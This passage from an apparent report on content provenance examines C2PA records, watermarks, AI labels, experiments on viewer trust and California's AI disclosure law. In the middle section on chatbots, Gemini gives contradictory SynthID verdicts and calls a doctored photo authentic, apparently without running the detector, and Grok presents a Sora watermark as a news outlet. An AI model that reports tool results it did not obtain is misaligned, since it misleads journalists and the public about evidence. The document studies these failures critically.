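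A camera's signature cannot, on its own, show that a scene wasn't staged. Suppose a resident who wants compensation opens a fire hydrant, waits for the street to fill and photographs a neighbour wading through it. The signature, time and position are all correct, and a depth map wouldn't expose the staging because the street really does recede into the distance. NewscastStudio's *Why content authenticity matters now* (2026), an article setting out Sony's approach, describes proving that a real camera took an image as only the first step. The next is to verify that the subjects and scenery are real and that nobody manipulated them at the time of shooting.

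The water in the hydrant picture was real, so "the scene was real" is true in one sense. But the resident faked the cause, which a photograph seldom shows.

An old, unstaged photograph of a real flood can mislead people when someone posts it on social media with a caption that places it in a different town, and the photograph's signature doesn't cover that caption. IPTC's *What is Media Provenance?* gives the example of someone passing off a ten-year-old video of electoral fraud in one country as evidence of fraud in another country's current election, and it lists showing the correct context in such cases as one of the benefits of C2PA. That works if the file still has its record and the viewer opens it, but a person who recaptions an old video to mislead people has a reason to remove the record first.

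Jia and colleagues point out that a signed history can be valid and still omit the event under dispute. Suppose a photograph shows water in one dip in a road, with dry tarmac on either side, and somebody crops out the tarmac so that the road looks flooded. An editing program that follows the standard records the crop and may keep a thumbnail of the wider picture, so a careful reader could discover what is missing. But if the photographer had taken the same picture by walking closer or zooming in, there would be no edit to record. Someone filming a quarrel can mislead in the same way by starting to record a minute late.

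### What a record adds to other evidence

Although a record can't prove that Mill Road flooded, it can make the flood more or less probable. How much depends on how often a picture with such a record would turn up if the road had flooded, compared with how often it would turn up if it hadn't:

odds of a flood after seeing the picture = odds before × P(picture | flood) / P(picture | no flood)

Suppose an editor thinks there is a 20% chance that the road flooded, which is odds of 1 to 4, and then receives an unsigned picture of the flood. If the editor had a 50% chance of receiving such a picture if the road flooded and a 10% chance of receiving a hoax if it didn't, the picture multiplies the odds by 5. The odds become 5 to 4, a probability of about 56%.

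Suppose the picture came from a signing camera, and the signature covers the time and place. Few people own such cameras, so the editor had only a 5% chance of receiving this picture if the flood was real. But a hoaxer would have had to stage a flood or photograph a screen on the right street at the right hour, so the chance of receiving it as a hoax was perhaps 0.05%. The editor was therefore 100 times as likely to receive the picture if the flood was real, which raises the odds that it was real to 25 to 1, or about 96%.

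The signed picture is better evidence only because it is harder to fake. If somebody stands to win a large lawsuit, staging is much more likely, and if its probability reaches 1%, the ratio falls back to 5 and the signed picture is worth no more than the unsigned one. An editor therefore still has to ask who sent a signed picture and what they would gain from a flood.

Trusted timestamps are better for refuting captions than for confirming them. If a timestamp shows that somebody signed a picture in 2023, the picture cannot show a flood from this morning. A timestamp from this morning is much weaker evidence that the picture shows the flood, because somebody could have signed an old picture today.

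To confirm that the picture dates from this morning, the editor could check the river gauge, rainfall records and the shopfronts in the background, or phone somebody on the street. In *Content provenance and authentication for trusted content with C2PA* (2025), Hoffmann, Arcidiacono and colleagues of the European Broadcasting Union likewise place signed records beside detection software and other analytical tools, and propose connecting them to a database of known fakes and a geolocation tool.

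C2PA's explainer suggests that people judge whether content is true partly by their trust in whoever supplied the assertions. If a newspaper signs every picture it publishes, readers can, over time, compare its claims with later events and hold it responsible for those that turn out false. A forger can't sign as the newspaper without its key. In April 2022 a fake BBC video with the broadcaster's logo blamed Ukraine for a missile attack on a Donbas railway station that killed 57 people. Laura Ellis, the BBC's head of technology forecasting, told IBC, the organiser of a broadcasting trade show, that all the BBC could do was "tweet denials". If the BBC signed all its videos, viewers could notice that a fake had no signature, but only if their apps displayed signatures and they expected to see one.

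A genuine BBC signature doesn't show how the BBC's journalists know what they report. IPTC describes a trial in which the BBC tried to show this by attaching its verification team's checks to selected stories on its website. The signed statement in these stories comes from people who investigated whether the picture was true. This is probably as close as signed records can get to certifying truth, and readers still have to trust the BBC about the result. Surveyed users responded very positively, which suggests that they liked the extra information but doesn't show that it helped them judge any story correctly.

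### Real footage that somebody calls fake

People embarrassed by genuine footage can claim that AI made it, and such denials become more believable as the public learns how good the fakes are. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the *liar's dividend*. Sam Gregory, the director of WITNESS, which helps journalists and activists verify contentious media, has presented cases of real content that appeared fake, according to Digital Watch's *Deepfakes for good or bad?* (2025).

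Some campaigns may even aim mainly to create doubt. Ukraine's national news agency reports an expert's view that hostile actors are increasingly giving up on convincing audiences of anything in particular (*Новою метою дезінформації стала «когнітивна ерозія»*, "'Cognitive erosion' has become the new aim of disinformation").

A signature made at the moment of capture is strong evidence against the claim that a video is AI-generated. Suppose the guest who filmed the candidate insulting voters at the private dinner used a phone that signs its videos. If the candidate calls the video AI-generated, the guest can hand over the original file, and anyone can check its signature. The candidate then has to claim that somebody tampered with the phone or filmed a screen, which is harder to believe and easier to test, for example by examining the phone and speaking to other guests.

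The candidate might instead admit that the dinner took place but say that the guest cut out an actor's joke that explained the remark, or that the candidate was quoting an opponent. The signature cannot settle either claim; only the full recording or a witness could.

Ordinary evidence can also disprove a false claim that real content is fake. Under Canadian Judicial Council guidance, summarised in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026), judges should decide claims of fakery on the rest of the evidence, without accepting them just because the technology exists or dismissing them out of hand. In the Ontario case *R. v. Medow* (2025), the court accepted that deepfakes are real and improving, but rejected unsupported claims that somebody had manipulated police body-camera footage.

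### A broadcaster in wartime

Ukraine's public broadcaster, Suspilne, began testing signed photographs on its website in 2026, with the BBC's support. A grant paid for two professional cameras that support C2PA and for services that transfer and process the pictures securely. Visitors can open a "cr" mark on a photograph to see who published it and which edits were recorded. Suspilne also has a certificate that identifies it as the publisher and plans to extend the system to audio and video.

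A provenance summit in Tokyo on 13 October 2026 covered the broadcaster's experience with AI disinformation, among other subjects. The journalist Nobuyoshi Kodera reported on the event in *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報* ("AI disinformation spreading in Ukraine"). Kodera writes that people first expected signatures to help expose fakes, but that AI images now have few visible flaws, so the task has become how to sign genuine content.

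That is harder for television than for a website. Broadcasters want an unbroken record from the camera lens to the viewer's screen, which they call "glass to glass". Kodera reports that Adobe Premiere supports C2PA but that specialised news-editing programs don't, and that stations also need compatible servers and encoders. He lists five jobs for a newsroom:

- sign at capture
- use the organisation's own identity
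- audit what the content management system keeps
- require C2PA support when buying equipment
- measure how many credentials survive the workflow

All five help the newsroom show where its pictures came from. According to Kodera, checking facts depends instead on the time and staff that news broadcasters devote to it.

Some of Suspilne's own descriptions overstate what the system can do. One of its developers says that users should not need cryptography "to know whether an image can be trusted", because transparent algorithms "under editorial supervision" will check for them. The algorithms can establish that the file is intact and was signed with Suspilne's certificate. Editors have to determine whether the photograph shows the street named in the caption on the day in question. Two signing cameras can't cover a war, so most pictures from the front will arrive without a camera signature,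 and editors will have to check them by telephoning sources, comparing landmarks and finding other footage of the same event.

Suspilne's producers hope that audiences will also be able to recognise its archive material, which goes back to the 1920s. If Suspilne signed a 1920s film today, the signature would show that Suspilne published that copy. Whether the film shows the event named in the catalogue depends on the people who shot, labelled and looked after it.

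## Cases and experiments: marks taken for verification or endorsement

People often read a mark more broadly than its makers intended. In May 2024 Meta began labeling posts across its platforms "Made with AI", and photographers soon found the label on pictures they had only retouched. According to Meta's account in Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*, the label appeared even on content with minor AI edits, which surprised many creators. The label was accurate in a loose sense, since an AI tool had played some part in those pictures, but it did not distinguish a picture with a retouched sky from one with an invented street.

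In July 2024 Meta changed the wording to "AI info", which people can click for an explanation. PhoneArena reports that Meta admitted its labels had not always matched people's expectations. *Content Authenticities* (Moruzzi, Tallyn and colleagues, 2025) notes that LinkedIn also at first marked whole images as AI-generated when someone had edited only a small region.

Viewers could easily mistake a statement about one step in a picture's history for a statement about the origin of the whole picture. A news photographer whose work is taken for synthetic also loses credibility on whether the events happened. The new label, "AI info", avoids this overstatement by being less specific. It can appear on a fully generated image of a flood and on a real photograph from which somebody erased a leaf, and a viewer who doesn't click can't tell which it is.

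### Retouched portraits of real prisoners

AI editing can discredit a true story even when no platform adds a label. On 21 April 2026 Donald Trump posted a collage of eight Iranian women's faces, with a screenshot of an activist's claim that Iran was preparing to hang all eight, and asked Iran's leaders to release them. Alimardani (2026), in *The Real Iranian Women Protesters Trump Made Look Synthetic*, explains that the photographs were real but someone had visibly altered them, with stylised black backgrounds, beauty filters and the smoothing typical of AI retouching.

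Iran's judiciary called the post "fake news" the same day, saying some of the women were already free and the others faced prison at most. That was not the whole truth either, because human rights organisations had documented the arrests or disappearances, and one of the women, Bita Hemmati, had a confirmed death sentence. A day later the Iranian embassy in South Africa posted eight fully AI-generated portraits of women, with a joke about asking Trump to save them too. It turned on the platform's AI label, which was accurate. The label also helped the joke, which depended on viewers equating the real women in the retouched photos with the invented ones.

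Alimardani, who works at WITNESS, and the groups that had documented the cases corrected the mistake. People had confused where the portraits came from with whether the women's stories were true. A full provenance record would have let viewers compare each retouched portrait with the original photograph, but it could not have shown which of the women faced execution.

### A chatbot between the reader and the detector

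On 22 January 2026 the White House's official X account posted a picture of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong weeping during her arrest over a protest in Saint Paul, Minnesota. Less than an hour earlier, Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem's account had posted the original, in which Levy Armstrong was calm (Fortune, 2026).

The Intercept asked Google's Gemini chatbot, as Google advises, whether a picture contained a SynthID watermark, and published a story based on the answer. Its reporters then repeated the test and got two different answers (*Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide*, The Intercept, 2026).

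| Test on 22 January | Gemini's answer about the weeping picture | Property the answer concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Before publication | SynthID indicates that Google AI likely generated or modified all or part of it | Origin |
| Some hours later | It is "an authentic photograph" (no mention of SynthID) | Origin and, to most readers, truthfulness |
| Less than an hour after that | SynthID indicates that Google AI did not make it; other AI tools are possible | Origin, for Google's tools only |

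Google said it could not reproduce the first result but did not explain the discrepancy. Outsiders had no other easy way to look for the watermark, so they couldn't tell whether Gemini had first reported a mark that wasn't there or had later missed one that was.

The third answer could be correct even if the picture was doctored, since the White House might have used another company's tool. The second answer did more damage because the reporters had asked about a watermark and Gemini told them whether the photograph was real. Gemini also described Levy Armstrong as looking stoic, which fits Noem's version and not the picture in question. It may have answered from the conversation without running the detector.

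Older kinds of evidence settled what had happened. Noem's photograph showed a calm face, and Levy Armstrong's lawyer, who was present, said that she had not cried. The White House did not dispute the alteration, and its spokesperson said that "the memes will continue". The image was clearly authorized, since nobody doubted that the account was official, but authorization did not show whether the tears were real.

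In July 2026 the fact-checker Maarten Schenk found a similar fault while investigating a video. He reports in *Warning* (Schenk 2026) that Gemini contradicted its own earlier SynthID result for the same file, and that under certain conditions it consistently gave false positives and false negatives by mixing up results within one chat. A detector that runs the same calculation on the same file should return the same score, so the variation probably arose in the chatbot that relayed the results. A watermark detector's published error rate doesn't include such mistakes.

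Google launched a dedicated checking page on 7 October 2026. *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) describes it as a way to identify content made with Google's AI or with tools from its partners. Two weeks later Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, reported that Google's detector had described five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said they weren't. Google updated the tool after the investigation.

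Such a disagreement has two possible explanations. The detector may have reported a watermark that wasn't there. Or someone on a politician's staff may have sharpened a picture with a Google tool, in which case the result was right and the denial was honest, because few people think of sharpening as AI editing. The words "made or edited" cover both a fabricated crowd and a brightened sky, a problem Meta had tried to fix in 2024. Google's decision to update the detection tool suggests that it found a fault in either the detection or the way the tool presented results.

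### Test results used as accusations

Both of those cases began with an actual watermark check. In the war that began with US and Israeli strikes on Iran in February 2026, people also claimed that genuine photographs were fake and presented images that only looked like test results as proof.

The photojournalist Erfan Kouchari photographed the aftermath of a strike on Niloofar Square in Tehran on 1 March, and the Telegraph and the Guardian published the pictures. An X user who claimed to be a visual effects artist then posted coloured "heatmaps" of them, along with answers from Gemini and ChatGPT, and called the photographs "very likely all AI-generated". For *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War*, anlen and Alimardani (2026) asked two specialists to look at the heatmaps. Nikos Sarris said that detectors for AI-generated images usually assess a picture as a whole and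 don't mark out patches. İlke Demir thought the heatmaps were probably AI-generated themselves and noted that their legend made no sense.

Kouchari posted his original and edited versions side by side. The edited ones were heavily processed, but the same three people stood in the same positions in both. The post got 615 likes before he deleted it. Better evidence was already public in the work of a second photographer, Hamid Vakili, who had recorded the same scene seconds later from another position. A signed camera record would have been harder to dismiss than an Instagram post. But Kouchari worked for a state-affiliated agency that many of the people who shared the heatmaps already distrusted, and a signature identifying the source would not have removed that distrust.

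A week later a group calling itself the Empirical Research and Forecasting Institute attacked a New York Times photograph of crowds in Tehran. It posted the output of *error level analysis*, a real forensic method that looks for areas of an image with unusual compression, and a "normal map", a 3D graphics rendering technique that can't detect AI. The journalist Craig Silverman, who calls such displays "forensic cosplay", found that the institute had run the analysis on a screenshot of an Instagram post, including the buttons and text around the photograph. A screenshot adds its own compression patterns, so the result had no bearing on the original. The newspaper replied that the analysis misrepresented how standard image compression behaves. The institute's thread drew more than 600,000 views.

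Real AI detectors also make mistakes on this kind of picture, even when people use them in good faith. In May 2026 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, asked detector makers why their tools flagged real news images. The chief executive of ZeroGPT blamed resizing, compression, unusual lighting, high contrast and blur, and added that pictures from conflict zones often have several of these features. AI detectors therefore tend to fail on the photographs that people argue about most. These errors are not failures of watermarks or signed records, but the public sees the same words, "likely AI", whichever method produced them.

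Many people who call footage or photographs AI-generated do so without testing them. Global Voices' *Iran's internet blackout as media event* (2026) describes how people who defended the Iranian government's crackdown in January 2026 called videos of it "fake", "old" or AI-generated, although independent checks and the families of victims confirmed the footage. A month later, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small graves for the children killed when US strikes hit a school in Minab, and accounts in the Iranian opposition abroad labelled it AI-generated. Alimardani and Rigot (2026), in *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*, report that later verification confirmed the photograph.

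They also describe a reversal attack from April 2024. Somebody used AI to add a third leg to an injured man in a photograph from Al Shifa Hospital in Gaza, and others circulated the altered picture as proof that images of Palestinian victims are AI-generated. The researcher Tal Hagin traced the original, but the altered version kept circulating. An obvious anatomical error served as the "mark" in this case, with no watermark or signature involved.

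In a case from May 2025, viewers made the opposite inference and took footage to be fake because they doubted its message. A video showed people in Gaza cheering as they queued at an aid site, and many viewers who distrusted the organisation behind it said that AI had made the footage. The forensics specialist Hany Farid found no signs of that. Alimardani and Rigot conclude that the footage was real but the framing deceptive, since the video suggested that Palestinians welcomed the operation. The viewers had good reason to doubt the message but were wrong about the footage's origin. A valid camera record would have corrected that mistake without showing that the message was true.

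### Logos mistaken for publishers

OpenAI's video generator Sora adds a visible watermark, an animated logo with the word "Sora", to its videos. NewsGuard gave chatbots watermarked Sora videos based on false news claims and asked whether the videos were real. One video illustrated an invented story that Pakistan had sent ten Chinese-made fighter jets to Iran in October 2025. xAI's chatbot Grok replied that the clip appeared to come from "Sora News", an outlet that does not exist.

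Grok had mistaken a mark of synthetic origin for a news publisher's logo, so a notice meant to make viewers cautious became a reason to believe the story. According to The Decoder, Grok failed on 30% of the videos with intact watermarks and ChatGPT on 7.5%, while Gemini recognised them all. People can make the same mistake, because broadcasters and AI tools both put their names in the corner of the picture, and a viewer who has never heard of Sora can judge the mark only by its placement.

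Visible logos are easy to misread and easy to copy. In June 2025 the Hong Kong fact-checkers at Annie Lab (2025) examined a viral clip with the logo of Google's video generator Veo. They treated the logo only as a clue, because anyone can add it to an authentic video, and also relied on a Google search result labeled "Made with Google AI". A politician's supporters could quickly add the same logo to a genuine but embarrassing recording to make it look AI-generated.

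### Claims made by promoters

Some misreadings come from the people who promote the marks. Golaszewski and colleagues criticize "misleading promotional materials" and public statements by C2PA's advocates that overstate what the standard can do. They cite a three-minute promotional video that Adobe released in 2025. They fear that policymakers and the public will trust the records more than the evidence warrants, and ask C2PA to clarify its claims and their limits.

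Their white paper predicts this harm but does not measure whether anyone who watched the video formed a false belief. The prediction is reasonable, since SSL.com's sales page for certificates overstates its product in a similar way. A buyer of a camera or signing service is much more likely to see the advertisement than C2PA's own statement that its records don't establish truth.

### The padlock and the blue check

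Web browsers long displayed a padlock beside the address of a site whose connection was encrypted. The padlock meant that nobody could easily read or alter the traffic in transit, and that a certificate authority had confirmed the server's control of the domain name. Many people read it as "this site is safe". But a fraudster who registers a misspelled version of a bank's address can get a free certificate for it, so the padlock appeared on fake bank sites too. Google's Chrome team reported in 2023 that only 11% of participants in its research had understood the icon's precise meaning, and it replaced the padlock with a neutral settings symbol that year. The comparison matters for Content Credentials because they depend on the same kind of certificate, and because the padlock was still widely misunderstood after more than two decades of use.

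Twitter's blue check originally marked accounts whose identity the company had checked, and users came to read it as a sign that the account was genuine and often that it was important. In November 2022, under Elon Musk, Twitter began selling the check to subscribers without confirming who they were. Within days, a fake Eli Lilly account with a blue check announced that insulin was now free, and the real drug company apologised for the confusion. Users have continued to read the check the old way. After US strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Tuquero (2025), in *False war imagery flooded social media after US attack on Iran*, found that accounts with blue checks had shared many of the false images. The check's meaning had changed while its appearance stayed the same. Content Credentials run a similar risk because, since version 2.0 of the standard, the names behind them have shifted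 from people and publishers to certified software.

### What people make of a provenance panel

Experiments can separate the effect of a mark from the politics around it. *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (Feng, Ritchie and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known test of signed records. In this online experiment, 595 people in the United States and Britain used provenance information to judge pictures and videos of the kind that circulate on social media. The researchers varied whether the media were honest or deceptive. They also varied the state of the record, so some participants saw credentials that the interface described as incomplete or invalid.

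The information often reduced trust in deceptive media, as its designers hoped, especially when the record revealed that somebody had combined several images into one. But an incomplete or invalid record also led some participants to disbelieve honest media. The researchers concluded that people confuse the credibility of the record with the credibility of the content. This is a serious problem outside the laboratory, where a record can become invalid because a certificate expired or a messaging app shrank the file. Andy Parsons, who leads the Content Authenticity Initiative at Adobe, co-wrote the study, so hostility to the technology can't explain this finding.

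Moruzzi and colleagues, who review this and related studies, report that Feng's team found that showing people the sequence of changes to a picture improved both trust and accuracy. A separate study by Sherman and co-authors found that naming the source helped people identify false information whatever the type of media, but that some participants overgeneralised a positive confirmation signal and so trusted content that could have been misinformation. A tick that means "the record is intact" raised belief in what the picture showed, which is the most important error to avoid with signed records.

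The review explains these results with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, reflective thinking. People scrolling through a feed will notice only a badge. A simple badge suits them but leaves out the detail that would prevent the misreading. A detailed panel helps only people who stop to open it, as journalists and picture editors do. This may be why provenance records look more useful to professionals than to the public.

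Moruzzi and colleagues held a workshop in July 2024 with 34 participants, mostly from creative industries, research and design. The participants wanted more information than "AI or not", and different information in different contexts. They had volunteered because they were already interested in provenance, and they had medium to high media literacy, so their preferences are a poor guide to what an ordinary viewer would understand.

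### Whether AI labels lower belief in true content

A label that makes people doubt a false post is useful only if it leaves true posts mostly alone. Let T be the average belief, on a scale from 0 to 100, that people give to true posts, and F the belief they give to misleading ones. Their ability to tell the two apart is

D = T − F

Suppose T is 60 and F is 40, so D is 20. If a label lowers both by 10 points, D stays at 20, and people are more suspicious but no better at telling true posts from misleading ones. If the label lowers F, for misleading posts, by 10 points and T, for true posts, by only 4, D rises to 26.

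*People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 participants in the United States and Britain. The experiments varied whether a headline was true or false, whether a person or an AI had written it, and how it was labelled. The label "AI-generated" lowered perceived accuracy and willingness to share in every case, including true headlines written by people. The effect was about a third as large as that of the label "false".

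Altay and Gilardi attributed the effect to participants' assumption that a headline labelled "AI-generated" had come entirely from a machine, with no human supervision. Photographers had feared that people would make the same assumption about Meta's "Made with AI" label. This explanation suggests that a more exact label, such as "AI removed an object from this photograph", might do less harm to true content, though the study used short text and its result may not carry over to pictures.

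*Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* (2025), by Wittenberg and colleagues, reports two experiments with a total of 7,579 Americans. The experiments compared labels that describe how an image was made with labels that warn that it might mislead. Every label tested reduced belief in the claim that came with the image. A plain statement that AI had generated the image made little difference to whether people said they would engage with the post.

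All the images in that study were misleading, so it measures the fall in F and can't show what happens to T. A label would probably also reduce belief in an AI illustration with an accurate caption, like the artist's impression of Mill Road. Moruzzi and colleagues report in their review that research on AI labels has found the same overgeneralised suspicion as research on misinformation warnings. They also cite a 2024 survey of the field by Hartwig and co-authors, which found that much of the earlier work is contradictory. This suggests that AI labels lower belief in true content to some extent, but nobody can yet say by how much for a realistic photograph in a real feed.

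### Whether unlabelled content gains credibility

When some posts have a warning, readers may assume that somebody has checked the rest. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) named this the *implied truth effect*. In their first experiment, 5,271 online participants judged news headlines. Some saw warnings on a portion of the false headlines, and the others saw none. The warnings modestly lowered belief in the headlines that carried them, but the false headlines without a warning were more credible to this group than to the group that saw no warnings. The same pattern appeared in a second experiment, in which 1,568 participants said what they would share.

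The effect can be rational. Readers who think that a platform checks everything can reasonably infer that an unmarked post is more likely to be true, and their mistake is in what they assume about the checking. Readers can make the same mistake with AI labels. If 20% of the pictures in a feed are AI-made, a reader who assumes that the platform labels 90% of them should think that an unlabelled picture has about a 2% chance of being AI-made. If the platform labels only about a third, as in the September 2026 audit of deepfakes, the chance is about 14%, roughly six times the reader's estimate.

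Platforms could reduce this error by publishing how much AI content they miss, but a feed has little room for such a figure. Pennycook and colleagues tried a different remedy, also marking some true headlines as "verified". The effect disappeared and even slightly reversed, presumably because participants understood that an unmarked headline was unchecked. The equivalent for pictures would be to display camera credentials as well as AI labels, which would help only while unsigned photographs are too common to arouse suspicion.

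These experiments tested warnings from fact-checkers. An AI label makes no claim about accuracy, so its effect could be weaker or take another form. Participants also judged posts in a single sitting, at the researchers' request. Such studies can't show what a label comes to mean to people who have seen it several times a day for years, which is when people came to misread the padlock.

### C2PA's advice to designers

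C2PA's *User Experience Guidance for Implementers* gives apps and websites non-binding advice on how to display C2PA records. The edition for version 2.2 of the standard opens with the principle that interfaces should avoid definitive claims about authenticity and give people information so they can judge for themselves. It divides that information into four levels.

| Level | What it contains | For the picture of Mill Road |
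|---|---|---|
| 1 | A small sign that a record exists | The "cr" icon beside the picture |
| 2 | A short summary: signer, trusted timestamp, how the content began | "Signed by" the camera's maker, with the time |
| 3 | The full history, including edits and ingredients | The crop, and the camera's original record |
| 4 | All the technical data, usually in a separate tool | Hashes, certificates and validation codes |

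Several of the document's recommendations address misreadings that have already occurred. It criticizes the phrase "Made with AI" because it doesn't show whether content is fully or partly generated, and can breed distrust if a creator has only touched up small details. It discourages labels such as "AI-edited" unless the display also gives verifiable context about the edit's effect, and it suggests highlighting the changed region. It advises designers against placing the icon on top of the picture or inside its pixels, where a forger could copy it. Visible generator logos such as Veo's can be copied in the same way. The document also names the implied truth effect as a risk.

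For the second and third levels, the guidance asks designers to distinguish what a device recorded from what a person typed, with wording such as "Recorded by the capture device" and "Entered by the creator". A viewer who saw the caption "Mill Road this morning" under the second heading would have a fair chance of noticing that it did not come from the camera. On a phone, though, most people will see only the icon at level 1, and the guidance does little to prevent misreading there. It tells designers not to add a sign of validity, because the icon alone should already indicate a valid record. It also welcomes the icon's resemblance to marks such as the copyright symbol, which "imbues the icon with a level of trust and authority". Choosing a shape for that effect conflicts with the principle that the icon should inform without endorsing and let viewers judge for themselves.

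A more practical fault is that the advice on broken records is inconsistent. If somebody edits a signed photograph in a program that ignores the standard, one passage suggests that the detailed view can still display the camera's record, with a warning that the provenance is incomplete. Another passage recommends hiding a record, or saying only that there is a problem with it, if its hard binding has failed. Such an edit makes the hard binding fail, so both passages apply. Two apps could follow the guidance, and one would show the flood photograph's history while the other hid it. Feng's experiment suggests that either choice will affect belief in the photograph, even if the edit was harmless.

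In its guidance, C2PA lists user research as an open issue, promises recommendations for news, shopping and social media sites once that research is done, and calls the document evolving. It states that viewers prefer a quick, digestible format but cites no study. In January 2026 Young and colleagues were still calling on C2PA to push for display standards based on research. They also want regulators who require visible marks to support a single standardised one, designed so that people interpret it the same way everywhere and are less confused when attackers inevitably abuse it.

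A useful test would include a separate question about each property. Researchers could show people the old flood photograph with its new caption, with and without the "cr" icon, and ask who signed the file, whether anyone has altered it, and whether Mill Road flooded that morning. If the icon improves the answers about the signature and leaves the answers about the flood unchanged, people are reading it correctly. If it also makes them more confident that the road flooded that morning, it is misleading them, even if the record behind it is accurate.

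## State disclosure laws: what they require a mark to say

Misreadings of labels matter more once the law makes labels compulsory. Four US states have passed laws requiring marks on some AI-generated pictures, video and sound. California's has applied since 2 August 2026 and Connecticut's since 1 October, while Utah's starts on 1 January 2027 and Washington's on 1 February. The statutes mostly require a company to disclose that its own system made or changed a file, although supporters often talk about separating real content from fake.

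California's statute does not require a mark to say "fake" or "real". However, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026), a staff analysis of a bill, sums up the state's plan in three steps: label all AI-generated content "fake", label much real content "real", and display the labels prominently online. Under that scheme, an accurate AI illustration of the flood on Mill Road would be labeled "fake", and the photograph of water from a fire hydrant would be labeled "real".

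### California's rules for AI generators

The California AI Transparency Act, SB 942, passed in 2024. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) postponed the act's start from January to August 2026 and added duties for online platforms, camera makers and sites that host downloadable models. Two more amendments, SB 1000 and AB 2713, became law on 30 September 2026, and SB 1000 took effect the same day. Guides published that summer are therefore out of date. Davis Polk's *Connecticut's AI legislation* (2026), for example, correctly reported at the time that California covered only systems with more than a million monthly users and that all four states shared one definition of provenance data.

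In the amended text, which the news organisation CalMatters (2026) publishes, a "covered provider" is anyone who makes a generative AI system that the public can use in California, however few users it has. The provider must put a *latent disclosure*, a machine-readable mark that people don't see, into any image, video or audio that the system creates or alters. The mark has to convey five things, either directly or through a link to a permanent website:

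- the provider's name
- the name and version of the system
- the time and date of creation or alteration
- a unique identifier
- whether the system created or altered the content

All five describe how the file was made. An AI picture of Mill Road under water could have a complete and accurate disclosure regardless of whether the road flooded, who ordered the picture, or whether the woman in the water agreed to appear.

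SB 1000 added the last item, which is ambiguously worded. A provider could read it as a duty to state which of the two happened. A platform could then distinguish an AI-generated image of a flood from a real photograph with a leaf erased, which Meta's "Made with AI" label failed to do. But a provider could also read it as a duty to state only that one or the other happened, and could then use the same stock phrase for both images.

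The duty does not apply to a "minor modification", which the Act defines by a list of techniques such as changing the colour, sharpening, resizing and cropping. An AI tool can therefore crop the dry tarmac out of a photograph, so that one puddle looks like a flooded road, without having to mark the result. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, an advocacy group that otherwise welcomed the bill, asked legislators to reconsider this exclusion.

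The mark must also be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with" and work with recognised industry standards, but only as far as is technically feasible. No single method meets both requirements well today. A C2PA record follows a recognised standard but is lost in a screenshot, while the most robust watermarks are proprietary. A provider that uses both probably comes as close as anyone can to meeting the requirements, but a court would have to decide whether that satisfies the law.

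WITNESS (2026) supported SB 1000 but pointed out that cropping or re-encoding a file necessarily breaks its link to a C2PA record. It proposed that an AI system making such an edit should issue an updated disclosure that links to the original. The enacted text omits this proposal. If someone asks an AI tool only to crop a marked picture, the old record will no longer match, and the tool has no duty to add a new one.

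Each provider must also offer a free tool that reads its marks. SB 1000 renamed this from "AI detection tool" to "disclosure verification tool", which is more accurate because the tool can find only the marks it is built to read. Providers may limit access to prevent misuse, which allows for defences against attackers who query a detector repeatedly. The tool may not display personal information unless the user concerned has agreed, after a warning that the information cannot be retracted from copies already in circulation. This is the Act's only real consent rule, and it protects the user of the AI system but not the people in the picture.

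### The visible label that California dropped

SB 942 had also required providers to offer users a visible label, but SB 1000 removed that requirement. Senator Josh Becker, who wrote SB 1000, argued that visible labels imply that unlabelled content is authentic and labelled content is suspect, whether or not either is true. The experiments on implied truth give this argument some support. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy objected that a visible label is still the easiest way for consumers to learn where content came from. Both are right, and without the label requirement, ordinary viewers in California now depend on platforms to show them what the hidden marks contain.

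Disability Rights California raised a different problem with audio marks, which affects people who use AI voices in place of natural speech because of conditions such as ALS or cerebral palsy. A mark would correctly show that a machine produced the sound, but listeners could wrongly assume that a machine chose the words too. The mark could also reveal that the speaker has a disability. Legislators exempted systems designed mainly as assistive technology until 1 January 2029 and set a $50,000 penalty for falsely claiming the exemption. After that date, the mark must indicate whether the system is assistive. This helps listeners understand why the speaker uses an AI voice, but discloses the disability more explicitly.

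### Licensees, downloads and penalties

A provider can mark only what its own system produces, so the Act also covers companies that license and modify a system. If a provider knows that an identifiable licensee has made the system non-compliant, it has 72 hours to end the licence or notify the licensee. A notified licensee must fix the system or stop using it, and report back within 96 hours. If the licensee doesn't comply, the provider must report it to the Attorney General. The provider has no duty to monitor licensees.

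WITNESS had asked legislators to keep licence termination in the bill, calling it the only way to stop a licensee that removes the marks. GitHub, Mozilla, Hugging Face and Black Forest Labs had argued that such a rule is incompatible with open-source licences. The Software Freedom Conservancy disagreed, and WITNESS adopted its reasoning that the GPL, a common open-source licence, already ends when a user violates it. The enacted text makes termination optional for the provider.

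From 1 January 2027, sites that offer models for download may not knowingly host a system that doesn't place the required marks. This is the Act's main provision for open-weight models, and it now extends to small developers because SB 1000 removed the user threshold. It can't affect copies that people already have, and it will be hard to enforce against someone who deletes the marking code on their own computer.

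The Attorney General, city attorneys and county counsels can sue for $5,000 per violation, and each day of a violation counts separately. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) reports that SB 1000 narrowed an exemption that had covered films, television and streaming, leaving only video games without user-generated content exempt.

### What platforms and cameras must disclose in California

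From 1 January 2027, the Act also covers social networks, search engines, file-sharing services and mass messaging services with more than 2 million monthly users. They must check the content they distribute for provenance data, let users inspect that data, and not knowingly strip it.

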